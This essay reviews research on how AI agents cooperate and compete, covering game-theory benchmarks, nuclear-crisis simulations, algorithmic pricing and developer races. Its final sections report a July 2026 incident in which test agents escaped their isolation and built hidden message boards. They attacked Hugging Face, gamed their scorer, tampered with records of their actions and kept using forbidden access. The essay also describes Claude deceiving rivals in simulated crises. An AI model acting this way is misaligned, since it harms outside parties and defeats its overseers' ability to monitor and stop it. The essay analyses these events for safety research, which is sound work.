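| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 77% | 57% | 80% | 61% |

In the coordination game, the players only need to choose the same option. In a harder version called Battle of the Sexes, they also need to match, but each prefers a different option, like the two scheduling assistants described earlier. The models succeeded in 47% of these, about as often as two players would by tossing coins. In the sixth game, where one option is best for everybody, they almost never failed.

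Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and success. The larger Claude and Llama models did better than the smaller ones, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4o.

A model can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without understanding it. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify which game a story described, GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 11%, which is worse than guessing. Yet when each model played against itself, Llama cooperated more often. It may have picked the option that sounded more responsible without taking into account that the other had a higher payoff.

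Understanding seems to help more when agents' interests coincide. Models often matched in the coordination game by picking whichever option came first, and shuffling the options lowered their performance by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped only 3 to 6 points, presumably because they relied more on the content of the story. But in the stag hunt, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated with copies of themselves only 31% of the time, perhaps because cooperating in that game is risky when the partner might not.

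### The same games without the stories

Much of the cooperation disappeared when Cobben and colleagues replaced the stories with a payoff table whose actions were labelled A and B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 98% mutual cooperation to none. The 14 models they could still test reached mutual defection 91% of the time on average. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories had a milder effect, lowering the success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points. Some models' rates fell by 15 to 30 points, while others hardly changed.

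Claude's cooperation in the stories is therefore not a general policy of cooperating. It might reflect concern for the people in the story, which would be sensible, since a bare table has nobody to harm. It might also reflect training to give responsible-sounding advice. An agent that handles real negotiations may see something between a story and a bare table, such as a spreadsheet of costs and prices, and we can't tell from these results whether it would cooperate.

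Adding a sentence or two about an institution could raise the success rate. Cobben and colleagues tried five such additions on six models, which succeeded 62% of the time without them. Describing a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised this by 31 percentage points, while describing binding contracts raised it by 3. The mediator's text contains the recommended action, so some of the gain probably reflects only how readily models take advice. A real mediator would also have to work out the right recommendation and earn both sides' trust.

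In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Models often drove straight when told that the other side would swerve, and they crashed because both sides had been told the same thing.

Most of these figures come from models playing themselves, which makes the cooperative ones look better. Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models to calculate how each pair would have done. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 88% with itself to 67% with others, excluding unreadable answers. It was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the worst for 14. In a single round, a cooperative agent can protect itself from a partner like Grok only by recognising which model it is facing.

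In any such benchmark, the models may have seen the material before. GPT-5.1 wrote these stories for the study, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them, but their training data certainly included a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their near-uniform defection in the bare tables may therefore be recall as much as reasoning. Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model look for signs of this in 2,666 samples of reasoning, and it flagged 0.34% of them. This is only partly reassuring, because for half the models examined only summaries of the reasoning were available, and a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

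The models also acted as advisers in single-round games and had nothing at stake. Cobben and colleagues expect similar results in games with more players or unequal roles, but accept that this expectation does not extend to repeated play, where reputation can sustain cooperation.

### Free-riding by reasoning models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) studied repeated play in groups of seven copies of a model over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven agents shared a pot, each token returned 1.6 to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that put it in.

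Each round, every agent also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Each token spent on rewarding another member gave them 1 token, and each token spent on punishing them took 3 from them. Everyone had another 20 tokens to spend this way or keep. An agent therefore earned 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything.

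A lone free-rider among six full contributors would earn about 67, 15 more than by contributing. But if each of the others spent one token to punish it, the free-rider would lose 18. Small punishments can therefore make free-riding unprofitable if enough agents are willing to spend tokens on them.

The table counts an agent as free-riding in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average earnings per round |
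|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The last five rows are OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's groups ended up contributing nothing. o1-mini often explained, correctly, that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could punish it. In the experiment that inspired this one, groups of people contributed 18.3 on average. They relied mainly on punishment, while all the models preferred rewards.

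It is less clear that the reasoning itself caused this. When o3-mini reasoned harder, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6, but its earnings fell because the agents punished each other so much. Contributions of 12.6 should have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens per round. Instead they earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. This result comes from a single run, as do the figures for o1-preview, while most other models had five runs.

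The reasoning models also differ from the others in how OpenAI trained them, and they may have learned from practice on mathematics problems to treat a game as something to solve. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules and wording for Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models largely persisted.

The GT-HarmBench results allow a rough check on newer models. Three of the 15, GPT-4o and the two Llamas, don't reason before answering, and they averaged 80% mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. The other 12, which were set to reason if they could, averaged 39%. Reasoning models therefore still tended to cooperate less in 2026, although Claude Opus 4.5, which reasons, was a large exception and cooperated more than any of the others. What a model reasons about seems to matter more than whether it reasons, since in the reasoning that Cobben and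 colleagues examined, arguments about maximising one's own payoff went with bad outcomes and arguments about everyone's welfare went with good ones.

An earlier experiment called GovSim gives some evidence in the other direction. Agents drew on a shared resource that would collapse if they took too much. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently ran it down despite good intentions. Agents like that need more foresight, whereas o1-mini understood its situation quite well and acted selfishly. Greater capability should help with poor foresight but might make selfishness worse.

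In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that making models more capable won't by itself make them cooperate. They imagine booking agents that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants that overbook in response. Fully booked restaurants end up half empty, even though every agent does its job well. The more effectively an agent exploits a pattern in how others behave, the more reason those others have to change their behaviour. The paper reports no experiment, but its argument points to a real limitation of fixed benchmarks, in which nobody reacts to what the model does.

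### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports simulations run at King's College London in which each side reacted to the other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

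Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The two actions took effect at the same time. The models saw descriptions of 30 options but not their scores, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The first use of battlefield nuclear weapons scored 450, and a threat of all-out attack scored 850. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more severe than the model had intended, and its rival couldn't tell when this had happened.

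In 20 of the 21 games at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, and in 16 at least one side threatened an all-out attack. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

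| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out attack | Average prediction error, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 85 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 97 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 149 |

Claude deceived its rivals selectively. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases. Its rivals failed to adjust even though they could see the record. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, so its rivals didn't trust it, and it won least. GPT-5.2 was about as reliable as Claude overall, but in games without a deadline it consistently held back, and its rivals took advantage.

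A model could predict its rival well and still lose. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's predictions were nearly as accurate as Claude's, but it lost every game. It tended to expect too much restraint from its rivals, but it also recognised in its notes that they were exploiting its caution and did not change how it played.

GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when games had a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory with two turns left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out attack and won. Payne suspects that training had taught GPT-5.2 restraint, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode that restraint. A simpler explanation for at least part of the change is that threats to retaliate deter less near a known last round.

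### What the crisis game rewards

The most important objection is that the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while its rival pressed on lost territory, and the models could see this from earlier turns. Payne finds it alarming that they never conceded, but a player trying to win under these rules would do roughly the same. The result is still informative because the models had been reminded how devastating nuclear war would be, as Payne notes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), and they mostly played to win anyway.

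The role-play may also have pushed the models to escalate. One leader's profile describes him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios told the model that its opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles, and that identical prompts produced very different behaviour. In the same alliance crisis, for example, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. This is a good argument that the prompts don't explain the differences between models, but they could still explain what the models had in common, such as never conceding.

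The models have presumably also read the Cold War strategists whose ideas they seemed to confirm. Payne sees a familiar setting as an advantage because models can draw on what they know. He also says that Cold War habits would have led to more careful crisis management than he saw. That is fair, but the models' familiarity with the strategists makes the games weak evidence that the strategists were right.

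Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a split as uneven as 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 would occur about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may account for some of the change. Payne points to his earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, where models from the same three companies showed similar styles.

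The simulated crises also had no real stakes. Payne responds that armed forces already use AI for analysis and advice, so it matters how these systems reason about a crisis, even though nobody proposes to let a chatbot launch missiles.

Payne didn't rank the models by capability, which is the main limitation for the question of unequal agents. Claude Sonnet 4 won the most games although it was the oldest of the three, and two of the models swapped places when the games had a deadline. Willingness to escalate had more to do with who won than any obvious difference in ability.

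Claude models look hawkish in Payne's games and the most cooperative in GT-HarmBench. The results don't strictly conflict, because the versions differed and Claude led a country in Payne's games while it gave advice in GT-HarmBench. But Claude Opus 4.5 went from almost always cooperating to never cooperating when it saw the payoffs without the story around them, so a change of setting alone can produce a gap this large. Payne recommends testing models with and without time pressure before calling them safe. Testers should surely also try them with and without a story, and against partners other than themselves.

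## What has been observed in markets, among developers and in agent incidents

Shops' pricing programs have competed for real money for much longer than language-model agents have. Many are simple, and the best-documented difference between them is speed, which is separate from capability. But they show what can happen when one shop can react sooner than a rival and both shops know it.

### Fast and slow sellers

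For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers of these products. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* names Amazon, Walmart.com and Target.com among the retailers Brown and MacKay have studied. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

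Brown and MacKay's model shows why a quick rival can drive everyone's prices up rather than down. Suppose two shops sell the same medicine to 20 customers a day. At equal prices each gets ten customers, and a shop gains one customer for every dollar it charges below the other's price. If we ignore costs, a shop's most profitable reply to a rival's price *P* is (10 + *P*)/2.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop earns | Fast shop earns |
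|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose at the same time** | $10 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| **Fast shop replies to slow shop** | $15 | $12.50 | $112.50 | $156.25 |

In the second row, the slow shop sets its price for the week, knowing that the fast one will respond within the hour. Undercutting is pointless, because the fast shop will cut its price too. A high price is safer than before, because the fast shop's best response is also fairly high. The slow shop therefore does best at $15. Both shops earn more than they would by choosing at the same time, and their customers pay higher prices.

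The slow shop commits to a price first and gets its Stackelberg value, but the fast shop earns more because it can see that price and undercut it. In Chicken, by contrast, the driver who commits does better.

The slow shop also has no reason to catch up. If it bought equally fast software and the two went back to setting prices at the same time, its earnings would fall from $112.50 to $100. Brown and MacKay likewise find that firms free to choose how often they change prices end up with different speeds. An unequal arrangement can therefore be stable because both sides prefer it.

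My example exaggerates the price rise, because nobody in it stops buying when prices go up. In the simulation that Brown and MacKay fitted to their data, pricing algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. Speed may not have caused the price gaps in the data, since the fastest retailer may also have lower costs or different customers. The model shows only that a difference in speed could produce the same pattern among otherwise identical firms.

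Simple pricing rules can also interact badly. Brown and MacKay mention two sellers of the same book on Amazon. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached nearly $24 million. Reaching that price from $100 would take about 52 rounds.

### Petrol stations that adopted together

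Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They found no effect when only one of two rivals had the better technology. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station may also buy software because its local market is already changing, so they used adoption decisions at the headquarters of each station's brand to separate the software's effect from the market's.

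Only stations with local competitors raised their margins after adopting the software. This suggests that the software did more than help stations judge what drivers would pay, since that should have helped local monopolies too. An earlier working paper by Assad and co-authors put the average rise at 9%. In markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. A later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, found that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

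The two studies seem to disagree about what happens when one firm gets better technology, perhaps because the speed gap between firms differed. A retailer that changes prices only on Sundays can't keep up with one that changes them hourly, but petrol stations often change prices several times a day, so software may have given a lone adopter little extra speed. Brown and MacKay suggest that the rise when both stations adopted the software came either from collusion or from both committing to automatic responses.

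In both studies the firms profited at the expense of customers, and neither shows the better-equipped firm profiting at the expense of its rival. Peace between unequal rivals can harm outsiders, and so could a settlement between AI systems.

### How long developers' leads last

In models of races between developers, a lead allows the leader to be cautious, so it matters how long leads last. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks these leads with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

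Companies overtake each other less often than this suggests. Some changes in the lead happen within one company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. Others are too small to be sure of. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7 and Google's slightly older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, but their uncertainty ranges are roughly 155 to 165 and 154 to 165.

The group at the top has also been much more stable than the order within it. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap was never less than four months. But if any one American company stopped improving its models for seven months, its American rivals would probably pass it well before a Chinese company did.

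Epoch AI also measures how far open models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Between January and late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the closed one is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The real gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

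This lag reflects companies' release policies as well as their abilities. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. It scored 9 points lower than GPT-5, slightly more than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026. OpenAI knew how to build the better model but chose not to let people download it.

Closed releases are also an unreliable guide to the models laboratories have internally. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose company A is always six months ahead of company B internally, but releases a slightly better model only after B has overtaken its last one. The public lead would change hands with every release, while A's real lead stayed at six months. A company that releases everything immediately may look further ahead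 than it is. Rivals therefore can't rely on the public ranking to judge each other's unreleased models, and neither can a government deciding whether it has time to negotiate.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

The most serious incident so far involving many agents happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

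METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

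The agents had an unusually good basis for cooperation. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. METR says that some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them all needed a way to make the automatic scorer pass them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent's use of such a trick would not stop the others from using it. Cooperation was much harder for the three parties dividing 12 units in the earlier example, because any two could gain by dropping the third.

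Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, even though free-riding would have been the obvious choice. The agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little to lose, such as agents that had nearly used up their budgets.

One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Coordination often broke down, though, and some agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Others refused to join because they thought the attack was unethical. One that had hesitated for this reason went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

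The agents also badly misjudged their situation. Most had already worked out the secret codes by cheating, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so although the agents were capable enough to break into a professionally defended company, doing so did not improve their scores.

We can't tell from the incident how much of this came from capability and how much from numbers, speed or computing power. METR thinks that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, but finds it hard to say how much the coordination helped overall. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. When OpenAI later added its production instructions and software to the test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than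 100 in some cases.

### How the agents were stopped

Part of the attack ended, but not because of any known defence. Many of the agents' runs stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it first tried leading models for the analysis, but their safety rules blocked work on malicious code. It then turned to GLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attackers, meanwhile, ran with reduced safeguards. In an emergency, which model a defender is allowed to use may matter more than a modest lag between open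 and closed models.

OpenAI took longer to act, although it had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents communicating through a shared service, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board.

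Like the defended Go programs, OpenAI had protected itself only against attacks it had already seen. But it could also turn the agents off, which was a stronger option. It began to do so after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it blocked the test entirely and found that its agents were linked to the attack on Hugging Face. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used a model from that family, although on 29 July it found one more version running. It also had to clean up material the agents had left behind, some of which agents running a different model had used on 19 July to regain administrator access.

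The agents could get around individual defences but not a shutdown by the company that ran their computers. OpenAI could have shut them down much sooner if it had understood what was happening. This is only limited reassurance about more capable agents, because these agents don't seem to have been trying to avoid a shutdown. They did tamper with records of their own actions, successfully in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. But in every case METR saw, their stated reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

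OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so catching the same incident again is an easy test. METR didn't assess OpenAI's response. METR's investigation covered a period that OpenAI chose and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

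### What a pause can reveal

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller experiments continued. OpenAI says these measures came at significant cost and delayed its research.

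Several explanations could fit a pause like this. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a developer will be more cautious if it comes to see a disaster as worse, or if it has a comfortable lead. But OpenAI's agents had just gained administrator control of part of its research systems, so the company would have had to stop some work for repairs whatever it thought about the race. It also had reason to reassure customers and governments. We can't know what it would have done with a smaller lead, or without a public incident.

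OpenAI's stated concern is more believable because the company gave something up by delaying its largest run. However, outsiders can't check when that run would otherwise have started, so they can't tell how much the company gave up.

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided against interrupting a single evaluation. After the attack, the company accepted a much longer delay. OpenAI may have put speed first until the harm became public. But it says the leaders responsible for incident response in early July didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, so the problem may have been that the right people lacked the information.

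Better internal reporting would help in the second case but not much in the first. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. How often they follow this rule just before an important release would be better evidence of the company's priorities than a pause after a public failure.
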